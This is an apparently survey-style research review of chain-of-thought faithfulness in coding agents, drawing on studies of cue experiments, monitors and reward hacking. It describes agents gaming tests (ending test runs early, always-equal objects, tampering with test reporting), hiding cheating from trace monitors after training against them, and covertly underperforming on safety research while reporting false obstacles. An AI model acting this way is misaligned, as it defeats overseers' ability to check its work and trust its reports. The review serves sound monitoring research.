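Coding agents often act on mistaken assumptions about things more ordinary than access controls. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) searched 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent for tool calls that couldn't work because they assumed something untrue about the environment. One script imported `env` from a module that provides only `Env`. In another case, the agent tried to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file, but the tool treated "100" as a file name.

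Two researchers checked the candidate calls against the state of the files at the time, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 9,595 such calls out of 120,801, or about 8%. At least one occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. Mistakes about files and folders made up 43% of the total, and mistakes about Python modules and names another 42%.

The runs came from a dataset published in 2024, so the rate may be lower now. Shan and colleagues also built a detector that checks the assumptions behind a call before the harness executes it. In their own runs of SWE-agent on 385 tasks, the detector raised 50 warnings in 3,829 calls. That is a much lower rate, even allowing for the detector having missed more than a quarter of the known cases in an earlier test.

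The study examined the calls but not the reasoning, so it doesn't show how often a trace stated the false assumption. A failed call also doesn't always reflect a false belief, since an agent might import a package just to find out whether it is installed.

A trace can contain a false belief and still be faithful. Suppose the login agent writes that `auth.py` is in the `src` folder and tries to open it there, but the file is somewhere else. If that belief led to the call, the trace gives the real reason. In the deadline example, the trace might be right about the credential lifetime but give a false reason for editing the test. A reviewer who only checked the claims against the repository would flag the first trace, even though it is faithful, and miss the false explanation in the second.

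Some evidence suggests that false accounts of the environment can drive an agent's actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents built on two small Qwen models. The agents could move log files, one of which was locked. When they wrote their own reasoning, they never moved the locked file. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for a version in which the file was unlocked, the agents moved it in 43 of 114 cases with one model and 41 of 104 with the other. Editing only the statements about the lock in the model's own reasoning changed the move in only one case. The actions seem to have depended more on the plan that followed from the false belief than on the sentence that stated it.

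Correcting an agent can help show whether it made a mistake or misreported its reason. When Shan and colleagues' detector blocked a call and sent the agent an explanation of the error, the agent's first replacement call worked in 45 of 46 cases. We would expect this if the agent had been wrong about the files, although the block would have forced it to try something else anyway.

Agents can also follow a plan closely while misjudging the situation. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studied agents in which one model sets sub-goals and another acts on them. In 82.9% of the runs where the acting model followed the sub-goals perfectly, the two models still disagreed at least once about the current state. Replacing screenshots with text made disagreements less common for the stronger models but did not eliminate them.

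### Reasons written into the tool call

One proposal would require the agent to include a type and a written reason in every shell tool call. The type comes from a fixed list of seven, including collecting information, making a lasting change, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The same test command could be a hypothesis test if the agent expects a particular failure, or verification if it thinks the work is done. For a hypothesis test, the reason must state the belief and what would refute it. The harness rejects incomplete calls and logs the rest.

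Such a log would record what the agent declared when it made each call, even if the provider hides the raw trace. It would also allow some automatic checks. For example, if the agent labels a command as collecting information but the command deletes a file, the harness can block it without analyzing the task. A written reason can also reveal a false belief. In one trial, an agent wrote that a count of unique customers should be 4, when the instructions implied 7. Someone reading the log could have caught the error before the final check did.

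Chen (2026) makes a broader case in *Towards Structured, State-Aware, and Execution-Grounded Reasoning for Software Engineering Agents* for recording an agent's assumptions and expected results, then updating them as evidence arrives. If the login agent recorded that `auth.py` is in `src` and that its edit should make the test pass, the harness could check the location before the edit and the test result afterwards. Chen's position paper doesn't test the idea on coding agents.

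None of these records can prove that the stated reason produced the command. The agent in the deadline example could label its test edit as a lasting change, give the credential lifetime as its reason, and correctly predict that the test would pass, and it would pass every check. An agent can also easily get around simple checks on the type by accident. A check that looks for deletion commands or redirected output could miss an edit made by a Python script, which is how GPT-5.6 Sol made most of its edits in Badertdinov and Golubev's data.

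The order of the fields also matters because a model generates a call from left to right. A reason that comes after the command, as in the proposal's sample logs, can't have influenced it. Putting the reason first would at least make that influence possible.

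## Which influences on an action go unmentioned?

Comparing a stated plan with the next tool call can't reveal an influence the agent never mentioned, such as the deadline in the earlier example. Researchers address this by adding the influence themselves.

### The cue experiment

In a cue experiment, such as Zaman and Srivastava's with hints, researchers select the cases in which the outcome changed when a cue was added, then count how many of those traces mention the cue. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because an agent can act differently on two runs of the same task. Researchers can reduce this problem by running each task several times with and without the cue, and dropping tasks on which the agent is inconsistent without it.

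The design comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). One of the cues was a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards that position, but their written reasoning didn't mention the pattern. The models were older ones that reasoned step by step because the prompt asked them to.

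*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models with rewards for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. In most of these settings, the models mentioned the hint in their traces in under 2% of cases, and often wrote false justifications for the answer instead.

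It is disputed whether an omission alone makes a trace unfaithful, but either way a reader won't learn about the cue from the text. These early experiments also put their hints in the prompt, whereas much of what a coding agent reads comes through its tools, as source files, test logs, web pages and messages from other people.

### The same cue in a message and in a tool result

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how the model receives the cue. Their dataset, FACE-Eval, has 5,000 prompts with a cue and 100 without. Each prompt presents a scenario, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue describes the person the model is helping, for example as liberal or conservative, sceptical or deferential, or an expert or a novice.

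The cue appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, with the same wording in both places. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. For the login bug, the developer could type that the release goes out in an hour, or the agent could find that sentence in a file. The raw version would be a release calendar that the developer pastes into the message or the agent opens.

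A trace counted as disclosing the influence only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. A trace that noted the user was conservative and then argued the conservative side didn't count, so this test is stricter than the usual one. One run of a judge model labelled the trace without seeing the answer, and another labelled the answer without seeing the trace.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 answers follow the cued preference, and that 20 of those 50 have traces that record the decision. The cue-following rate (CFR) is 0.50 and the verbalised commitment rate (VCR) is 0.40. The share of all cued answers that follow the preference without recording the decision, which Gema and colleagues call the unverbalised adoption rate (UAR), is

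UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR) = 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30

The researchers tested fifteen models with published weights, ranging from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. In all fifteen, answers that followed the cue came with a recorded decision less often when the cue arrived through the tool, and also when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between the two routes ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

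Unverbalised adoption was also higher for tool results in every model, by between 0.03 and 0.21. OLMo 3.1-32B shows why both measures are needed. Its traces rarely recorded a decision to follow a cue from the tool, but these omissions hid little influence because its answers rarely followed those cues either.

Traces recorded the decision 13 to 14 percentage points more often for plain summaries than for raw material, even after adjusting for how clear the models rated each cue. To check whether raw material was harder to understand, the researchers also showed the cues on their own to eleven of the models. Each model identified the preference correctly in more than 80% of cases.

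The results are weaker evidence that the cues influenced each of these answers. Every scenario appears with each side as the user's preference, so a model that ignored the cues but always took a side would match them half the time. The overall cue-following rates were between 0.43 and 0.58. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without any cue, and the OLMo models' low rates suggest that coincidence produces matches less than half the time. Still, if cues from tools have less influence, a larger share of their matches would be coincidental, and the traces would record fewer decisions to tailor the answer partly because the models made fewer of them.

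Alternatively, models may have learned to acknowledge what a user tells them and to treat tool results as background. If the gap in unverbalised adoption were only a reporting habit, telling models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source should narrow it. This instruction narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often adopted cues in the user's message without mentioning them. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

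Some models showed less unverbalised adoption when they reasoned more. GPT-OSS-120B's fell by 0.05 to 0.12 when it went from medium to high effort, which made its traces about six times as long. Longer traces give the judge more text in which to find a statement of intent, so part of the drop may come from the measurement. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear decrease at its higher setting, but its traces grew by at most half.

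A reader might still be able to infer the influence from the rest of the transcript. GPT-5.6-Luna, acting as a monitor, scored how much each answer was tailored to a preference. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73 when it saw both the trace and the answer, and it did nearly as well with the answer alone. Adding the trace raised its AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 for cues in the user's message and had no detectable effect for cues from tools. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, the trace raised AUROC by 0.020 to 0.027 in all four conditions.

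FACE-Eval is quite different from a coding session. The researchers wrote the tool call themselves, and the model gave one response to a question of opinion or judgement, which it could adjust to a preference with little reasoning. An agent that uses a line in a log to find a bug may have to reason from that line step by step, which makes the line more likely to appear in the trace. The results are probably more relevant to influences that an agent can act on without such reasoning, like a deadline in a release calendar or a comment that makes a file seem risky to edit.

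### Casual remarks and library choices

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* covered four kinds of task, including coding. In the coding tasks, seven reasoning models, including three Claude 4.5 models, wrote short Python programs and were free to choose the library. Each model first did each task five times without a cue, and the researchers kept a task only if the model chose the same library at least four times.

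The researchers then added a casual remark to the user's message. In one version, the user had heard from a friend that the team behind FastAPI was being criticised for how it treated contributors. In others, the user mentioned that a colleague liked an alternative, or that a library's maintainers had made political donations. Depending on the model, 22% to 83% of the library choices changed.

In a matched version, the user told the model outright which library to use, gave the same reason, and asked it to leave that reason out of its explanation. The GPT-5-based monitor was given the remark to look for but not told whether the model's choice had changed. It agreed with human labels in 88.3% of 120 cases. The table shows how often the monitor detected the remark's influence when the behaviour had changed.

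| Task | Casual remark | Instruction to act on it and conceal it | Casual remark, with a system prompt to focus on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as an email provider | 16% | 62% | 5% |
| Rating essays, poems, job candidates or patients | 57% | 68% | 25% |
| Exam questions with a pattern in the example answers | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | 60% | – |
| Choosing a Python library | 93% | 94% | 57% |

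Influences were often easier to detect when the user had asked the model to hide them, because the model tended to discuss that instruction in its trace. An ordinary remark comes with no such instruction. Many of the better-known monitoring results come from experiments that told or encouraged a model to hide something, so they may make ordinary influences seem easier to detect than they are.

Detection was much higher for library choices than for everyday choices, even though both cues were casual remarks. One reason may be that the coding remarks named the library or its maintainers, and a model choosing a library would naturally compare the candidates by name. All the remarks were also stated directly in the user's message, the condition with the most disclosure in FACE-Eval. The models also had no files to open, so the 93% figure shouldn't be extended to remarks that an agent finds in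 a project file.

A developer might reasonably write the system prompts in the last column. The coding prompt told the model to concentrate on engineering factors, such as documentation and performance, and to treat other remarks about a library's team as background noise. Such prompts left much of the shift in behaviour in place but made it harder to detect. A significant part of the drop came from traces that discussed the remark and then explicitly dismissed it. A reader would probably take that as evidence that the remark had no influence.

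The effect varied a lot between models. When another coding prompt told the model to acknowledge non-technical remarks briefly and then rely on technical analysis, detection fell from 74% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only from 100% to 97% for GLM-4.7. Sonnet's drop is hard to interpret because the monitor saw only summaries of the Claude models' traces, and those summaries may have left the remark out.

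Everyday influences were easier to see when the model could link a product to the objectionable behaviour only by following a chain of company ownership scattered through the prompt. On the cues that the researchers could convert in this way, detection rose from 12% to 51% for everyday choices but barely changed for coding, from 84% to 82%. Most models had to write out their reasoning once the chain reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it reached fifteen. A more capable model may be able to act on a fairly complicated influence without writing about it.

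### Asking the agent afterwards

A developer who finds no explanation in the trace may ask the agent why it acted. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer such questions accurately, in cases where the researchers already knew the reason.

Researchers gave three open models fifty requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models included almost every time, such as Einstein for the scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace telling the model to leave that item out. A plausible version gave a mild reason, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name. In an extreme version, the reason was that the model hated humans and Einstein was one. The model continued from the inserted text as though it had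 written it, and the researchers then asked it why the item was missing.

| Model | Left the item out, extreme reason | Disclosed it when asked | Left the item out, plausible reason | Disclosed it when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 5.1% | 56.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 17.9% | 92.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 1.0% | 86.1% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasons clearly influenced the lists, but when asked, the models usually gave a false explanation, such as wanting to represent a range of scientific fields. In this experiment, a developer would have found the real reason by reading the trace.

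Hao and colleagues' counting method may explain some of the low disclosure. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own, so partial admissions didn't count. The paper is also inconsistent about which runs received the question. One passage describes only the runs in which the item had disappeared, and another describes all 30,000 runs with an inserted reason. If all 30,000 received it, the rates include runs in which the item was still on the list and there was nothing to disclose. This would matter most for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the item in 43.6% of its runs with a plausible reason.

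The researchers describe the false explanations as concealment, citing evidence that Qwen3-8B's activations during its explanations resembled directions associated with flattery and dishonesty. The highest correlations among the fifty requests were 0.56 for flattery and 0.41 for dishonesty, so typical values were lower. A model might also disown a hateful sentence in its reasoning because the sentence doesn't fit anything else it has written. The difference between extreme and plausible reasons suggests that a reason's content affects whether a model reports it, but not that the model intended to deceive.

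One of the disclosing answers referred to an instruction in the model's private thinking section, so that model could evidently still read the trace. A coding agent that can no longer read its earlier reasoning might give a false reason even if it has no tendency to conceal the real one. Hao and colleagues didn't test coding tasks, but the problem is likely to be at least as common when such agents do them.

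### Suspicion of being tested

Models do sometimes mention an influence that no one has pointed out to them. An agent may notice that a file looks artificial, or that an obstacle seems too convenient, and write that it is probably being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how OpenAI's models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test examined whether agents respect warnings they come across during long tasks, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

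Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the six models in the study wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well only when it detects an evaluation.

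The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the difference. The agent succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when the trace correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when the agent thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it, and in these cases the reader can find that reason in the trace.

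Those success rates show only a correlation, since the agents might have guessed correctly more often on easier cases. To test for causation, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the agents. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. An agent's written suspicion that it is being tested may therefore have little effect on what it does next, while its guess about the purpose can have a large effect.

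According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are too few for broad conclusions. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

The percentages also count only suspicions the models wrote down. A rate of 4.6% could mean that a model rarely suspected a test during real work, or that it suspected one more often without writing about it. OpenAI has warned that reasoning about oversight, which it calls metagaming, may not stay readable in the trace as training continues. The rate of stated suspicion would then fall even if the models still adjusted their behaviour to what they thought a test measured.

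An experimenter can look for such an effect without relying on the trace, by telling the agent that it is being tested and checking whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment of this kind, which its author calls very tentative. Peralice took a task on which Anthropic's Fable models often cheated and added a line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

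peralice's line indicated what the benchmark measured, and that kind of information also changed behaviour in OpenAI's study. This may explain why the line affected Fable 5.2, whereas Hsu and Arnesen found that announcing an evaluation had no significant effect. The Fable 5.2 result comes from a single task with an unusually obvious cue, so it doesn't show how the model behaves when it has to infer that it is being tested.

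## Do the traces disclose cheating on coding tasks?

Researchers plant cues because most influences on an agent leave no evidence of their own, but cheating on a coding task leaves evidence. Suppose the login agent changes `auth.py` to accept the test account without checking the credential. The failing test now passes, but a hidden test with a different account fails. A researcher can therefore detect the exploit without reading the trace, then check whether the trace mentions it.

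Companies already rely on models disclosing that they intend to cheat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) illustrates monitorability by explaining that a model that states this intention is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Models differ widely in how often they cheat. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan measured reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

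A hidden test shows what the code does, but not what the model thought it was doing. The login agent might have misread the task and thought the test account was meant to skip the check. Many tasks also have no hidden test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

### Traces that announced the exploit

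*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) examines a frontier reasoning model during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The agent worked in a code repository with tools and earned its reward when the tests passed. It found ways to earn the reward without completing the task, such as ending the test run early, making the testing software skip tests, or writing placeholder functions that the tests were too weak to catch.

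The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, review the runs. It flagged 60% of the runs with known exploits when it saw only the agent's actions and their outputs, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning traces. The traces helped because the agent often wrote in them that it was going to get around the tests.

The monitor that caught 95% of the cheating runs could see the actions as well as the traces, so that figure is not the share of traces that disclosed the cheating. But the gap between the two versions of the monitor means that at least 35% of the cheating runs were caught only when it had the trace. Recall also leaves out false alarms, and the figures come from a few exploits that the agent had learned to use repeatedly. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence about a capable agent doing real coding work.

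Baker and colleagues then reduced the agent's reward whenever the monitor judged that its trace revealed an intention to cheat. Light training of this kind made the agent cheat less and do better on the tasks. After more training, the agent still cheated at a significant rate, but its traces no longer revealed the intention. The 95% figure therefore applies to traces that had not been trained against the monitor.

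### Exploits that the reasoning leaves out

Traces can fail to disclose cheating even when training doesn't penalize them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard programming-competition problems. The tests had known weaknesses that let a submission pass by ending the test program early, returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or changing how the testing software reports results.

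The researchers counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it contained one of these three exploits, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check that the exploits couldn't bypass. They inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand and agreed with every label. This shows that the criterion rarely flags honest code, though it misses other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected outputs into the program.

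The reward was

*R* = 4 × pass × block + format

where pass is 1 if the weak tests passed, block is 1 if the response contained a complete reasoning block, and format is a score from 0 to 1 for laying the block out correctly. A model therefore had to write some reasoning to get credit for passing, but the content of that reasoning earned nothing.

Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the reasoning that came with each confirmed hack. It was told which exploit the code contained and classified the reasoning by whether it acknowledged the exploit (even in neutral terms), omitted it, or disguised it by giving it a false purpose. For example, reasoning disguised an exploit if it described a file that falsifies the test results as a safeguard against cheating.

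In the first experiment, the system prompt described the exploits, usually with a further message about whether to use them. The table gives the share of confirmed hacks that the model acknowledged in its reasoning. Each figure comes from a separately trained copy of the model.

| Message in the system prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
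| Please cheat | 98.0% | 98.7% | 91.0% | 99.3% |
| Only passing matters | 99.0% | 98.6% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| No further message | 2.0% | 97.7% | 20.3% | 100.0% |
| Do not cheat | 0.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 88.6% |
| Only dangerously misaligned AIs cheat | 1.0% | 1.7% | 59.3% | 89.9% |

Forbidding the exploits delayed the cheating and reduced it modestly. It affected disclosure far more in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which went from acknowledging nearly every hack to almost none. The larger Qwen model mostly omitted the exploit, while the smaller one often disguised it, in 61.2% of cases under the message about misaligned AIs.

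These results could arise even if the model doesn't set out to deceive. A model may be less likely to use a forbidden exploit after writing that it will. If so, the attempts that used the exploit and earned the reward would more often be those whose reasoning never mentioned it, and training would make using the exploit without mentioning it more common. Hu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

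In the second experiment, the models learned about the testing software from synthetic documents during an earlier stage of training, and the system prompt didn't mention cheating. The reasoning omitted or, less often, disguised about 30% of the confirmed hacks for both Qwen models and nearly all of them for Llama and Gemma. Gemma had acknowledged most of its hacks when the prompt described the exploits, so its disclosure may have depended on seeing that description. The larger Qwen model acknowledged more than before, rising from 2.0% of its hacks with a neutral prompt in the first experiment to about 70% in the second. The documents also taught that exploiting tests is misaligned, and the two experiments differed in other parts of the training, so no single factor accounts for the changes.

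Omission matters less when the code itself shows the exploit. After the document training, Gemma usually submitted a solution that contained only the command to end the test program, which any competent reviewer would notice. The exploits were also so short that the models didn't need to work them out in writing, and in the first experiment the models were told to reason briefly. Baker's agent had to navigate a repository over many steps, and an agent is more likely to write out a plan of that kind. The same difference may help explain why models that Chen and colleagues trained to exploit hints so rarely mentioned them.

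### What a model says about its own exploit

Hu and colleagues tested whether a model that describes an exploit as a safeguard has forgotten what the exploit does. They compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before reinforcement learning with the copy trained under the message about misaligned AIs. They asked six multiple-choice questions about the exploits, 48 times each. Both versions identified the exploits as reward hacks, so the training had not erased this knowledge.

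The researchers then asked open questions in two forms. One described a submission that ends the test program before doing any work and asked whether that was a genuine solution or a hack. The other asked the model to imagine considering this step in its own solution. The model sometimes called the step legitimate or a way to prevent cheating, but only when the question was about its own action. Training under the message about misaligned AIs made such answers more common, particularly for the exploit that ends the test program.

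Hu and colleagues call this self-referential rationalisation. The comparison is good because only the person taking the action changes. But it covers one small model, with 24 answers for each combination of exploit, question type and training stage. The questions also concern imagined actions, so the answers can't show what produced the disguised reasoning in the submissions themselves.

In a separate experiment, agents wrote code by following another model's plans. After every attempt, the researchers asked each agent whether its code solved the problem or bypassed the tests, and let it submit a new version. Every agent tested then delivered fewer hacks, although most still delivered some.

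### Evidence from outside the text

If a trace can omit an exploit, researchers need signs of cheating that don't depend on its content. TRACE, which Xinpeng Wang, Joshi and colleagues introduced in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2026), measures how early in a trace the model can give an answer that earns the reward. It cuts the trace at several points, forces the model to answer at each one, and scores the answers with the grader. The studies of commitment points force answers in a similar way, but TRACE records the reward instead of the model's preferred action.

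The idea is that an exploit usually takes less reasoning than a solution. Suppose two agents work on the same hard problem, and a researcher cuts off their traces at several points and forces each agent to submit code many times from each point. The pass rates below are invented.

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
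| Cheating agent | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both agents pass equally often with the full trace. If the researcher plots the pass rates and joins the points with straight lines, the area under the line is 0.39 for the honest agent and 0.78 for the cheating one. The cheating agent may have written pages about algorithms, but three quarters of that text added almost nothing to its score.

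A high value doesn't prove cheating, since an agent that finds a problem easy will also pass early. DeepSeek-R1 could answer many recall questions before it had reasoned at all, which isn't an exploit. The value should therefore be compared with values from honest attempts at the same problem. The measure could also miss an agent that reasons at length before it finds a weakness in the tests, which is plausible in a large repository.

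In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of cheating in the activations of Qwen3-8B. The model attempted competition problems in up to three turns and received test results after each turn. On some problems, it could edit the visible tests as well as its own code. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the 173,561 runs by checking the final files and test results for shortcuts such as tampering with tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 95.9% of the labels on a large earlier portion of the runs.

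The labels include failed attempts to cheat, such as when the agent deletes one failing test but another test still fails. Jiang and colleagues compared monitors trained on all shortcuts with monitors trained only on successful ones, using an AUROC that compares runs on the same problem. Where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained on all shortcuts scored between 0.962 and 0.998 at recognising an attempt, while those trained only on successful ones scored between 0.133 and 0.650. A score below 0.5 means the monitor generally rated runs with a shortcut as less suspicious than runs without one.

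Researchers who study disclosure also have to choose which exploits to count. Hu and colleagues examined the reasoning only for exploits that worked, so their disclosure rates don't cover failed exploits.

The best HACKTRACE monitor combined activations with features of the final files and scored 0.997, but this doesn't show that the model recognised its own cheating. In the test data, the agent had changed the tests in 98.2% of the runs that had a shortcut and editable tests, and the activations of a model that is rewriting a test file will reflect what it is writing. The monitor also doesn't check whether the model admits to cheating in its reasoning. It needs the finished files, so it can score a turn only once the turn is complete, while a version that reads only the activations can score a turn as the model writes. Researchers could use that version to find runs in which the activations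 indicate a shortcut but the trace shows no sign of one.

### When the trace made the monitor worse

Baker and colleagues' monitor caught more violations when it had more to read. In the UK test mentioned earlier, which Exame reports from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, the monitor caught fewer when it had more to read. The table shows both results in terms of missed violations.

| | Baker and colleagues, 2025 | UK test, 2026 |
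|---|---|---|
| Model under review | OpenAI reasoning model in training | GPT-6 Astra |
| Monitor | GPT-4o | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Task | Coding in a repository | Simulated security exercise |
| Missed when it saw only the actions | 40% | 19% |
| Missed when it also saw the full trace | 5% | 51% |

The card gives neither a cause nor the number of records. If both percentages are rounded shares of the same set of records, the set must contain at least 37, because no smaller number gives both 19% and 51%. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance in 37 separate cases, but it could if most of the records came from a few runs.

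GPT-6 Astra's failure to mention its violations in the traces can't explain the result on its own. The monitor had caught 81% of the violations from the actions alone, and it could still see those actions when the traces were added. Yet it stopped catching at least 32 of every 100 violations, about two fifths of those it had caught before. The added text must have changed how it judged the same actions.

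The monitor may have accepted the reasons given in the trace. An exploit that ends a test run early is clearly cheating once the monitor identifies it. But whether an action in a security exercise is a violation depends on what the agent was allowed to do, so a trace that argues the action was permitted could lead the monitor to miss a violation. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem.

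Two of Hu and colleagues' experiments show that reassuring information can sway models. In one, separate models reviewed submissions and blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more through when also told that the code had passed the weak tests. In the other, each agent in a chain wrote code after seeing examples from the agent before it. As one exploit passed along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, comments justifying it became more common and more persuasive.

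The researchers showed other models five examples from either the start of this chain or its sixth step, then let those models revise their own failed attempts. Qwen3-235B adopted an exploit in 15.8% of these cases after seeing code from the start and in 82.8% after seeing code from the sixth step. The code had changed along with the comments, so the justifications in the comments may not account for the whole difference. A monitor would also see these comments without the trace, because they were in the submitted code.

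The monitor may also have missed the violations because the two models are related. AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots, and an argument that persuaded GPT-6 Astra might also persuade its successor. A monitor from another company would have provided a useful comparison, but Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The trace's length could also have contributed by drawing the monitor's attention away from the actions. The missed violations alone don't distinguish between these causes.

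The two results are compatible if a trace's effect on the monitor depends on its content. Suppose, using invented rates, that a monitor catches 95% of violations when the agent states them in its trace and 20% when the agent argues there that they are acceptable. If the agent states the violation in nearly every trace, the monitor's recall will be close to Baker's 95%. If the agent states it in 39% of traces and defends it in 61%, recall will be about 49%, as in the UK test. Researchers could measure the real catch rates by sorting the traces as Hu and colleagues did and counting the monitor's misses in each group.

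Other recent evidence fits this account and suggests that traces are still useful to monitors. Exame mentions research presented at the ICML conference in which reading the trace exposed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the actions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi writes that monitors with both the trace and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. He also quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. That finding can't explain the UK result, because GPT-6.2 Astra was the monitor there.

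Some of the newest agents seem to disclose less than Baker's did. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes a report of an example from coding work in OpenAI's research. Researchers there noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. Most of the traces contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

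Here too, the researchers needed evidence from outside the trace. They built matched coding tasks, described some as safety research and others as capabilities work, and scored the results against a hidden list of requirements. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the requirements when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that this was strategic. He thought the model might find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. The traces offer some support for his view, since some contained a brief ethical doubt, but most contained no stated plan to cheat that a monitor could have flagged.

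## Does training make traces more or less truthful?

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, some copies of the same small model learned to admit nearly every exploit in their traces and others almost none, depending on the system prompt used in training. Training therefore partly determines what a trace reveals, even when the reward does not depend on the trace's content.

In a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, the model makes a group of attempts at one task, and training compares each attempt's reward *R* with the group's average:

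*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ)

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Every token in an attempt, whether in the trace or the code, has the same *A*.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the login bug and earns 1 if the failing test passes and 0 otherwise. In two attempts, it changes `auth.py` to accept the test account without a check, and the test passes. The agent states this plan in one trace but discusses expired credentials in the other. The remaining two attempts are honest but fail. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 gives each cheating attempt +0.5 and each honest one −0.5, so the misleading trace gets the same weight as the candid one.

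Rewarding outcomes can still favour informative traces when the model has to write out its working to succeed. This may be why Cox and colleagues found that the answers of a model trained to reason seemed to depend more on its trace. But even if an agent has to work out in writing how credentials expire, it doesn't have to mention that a deadline made it prefer editing the test.

### Pressure on the trace and on the output

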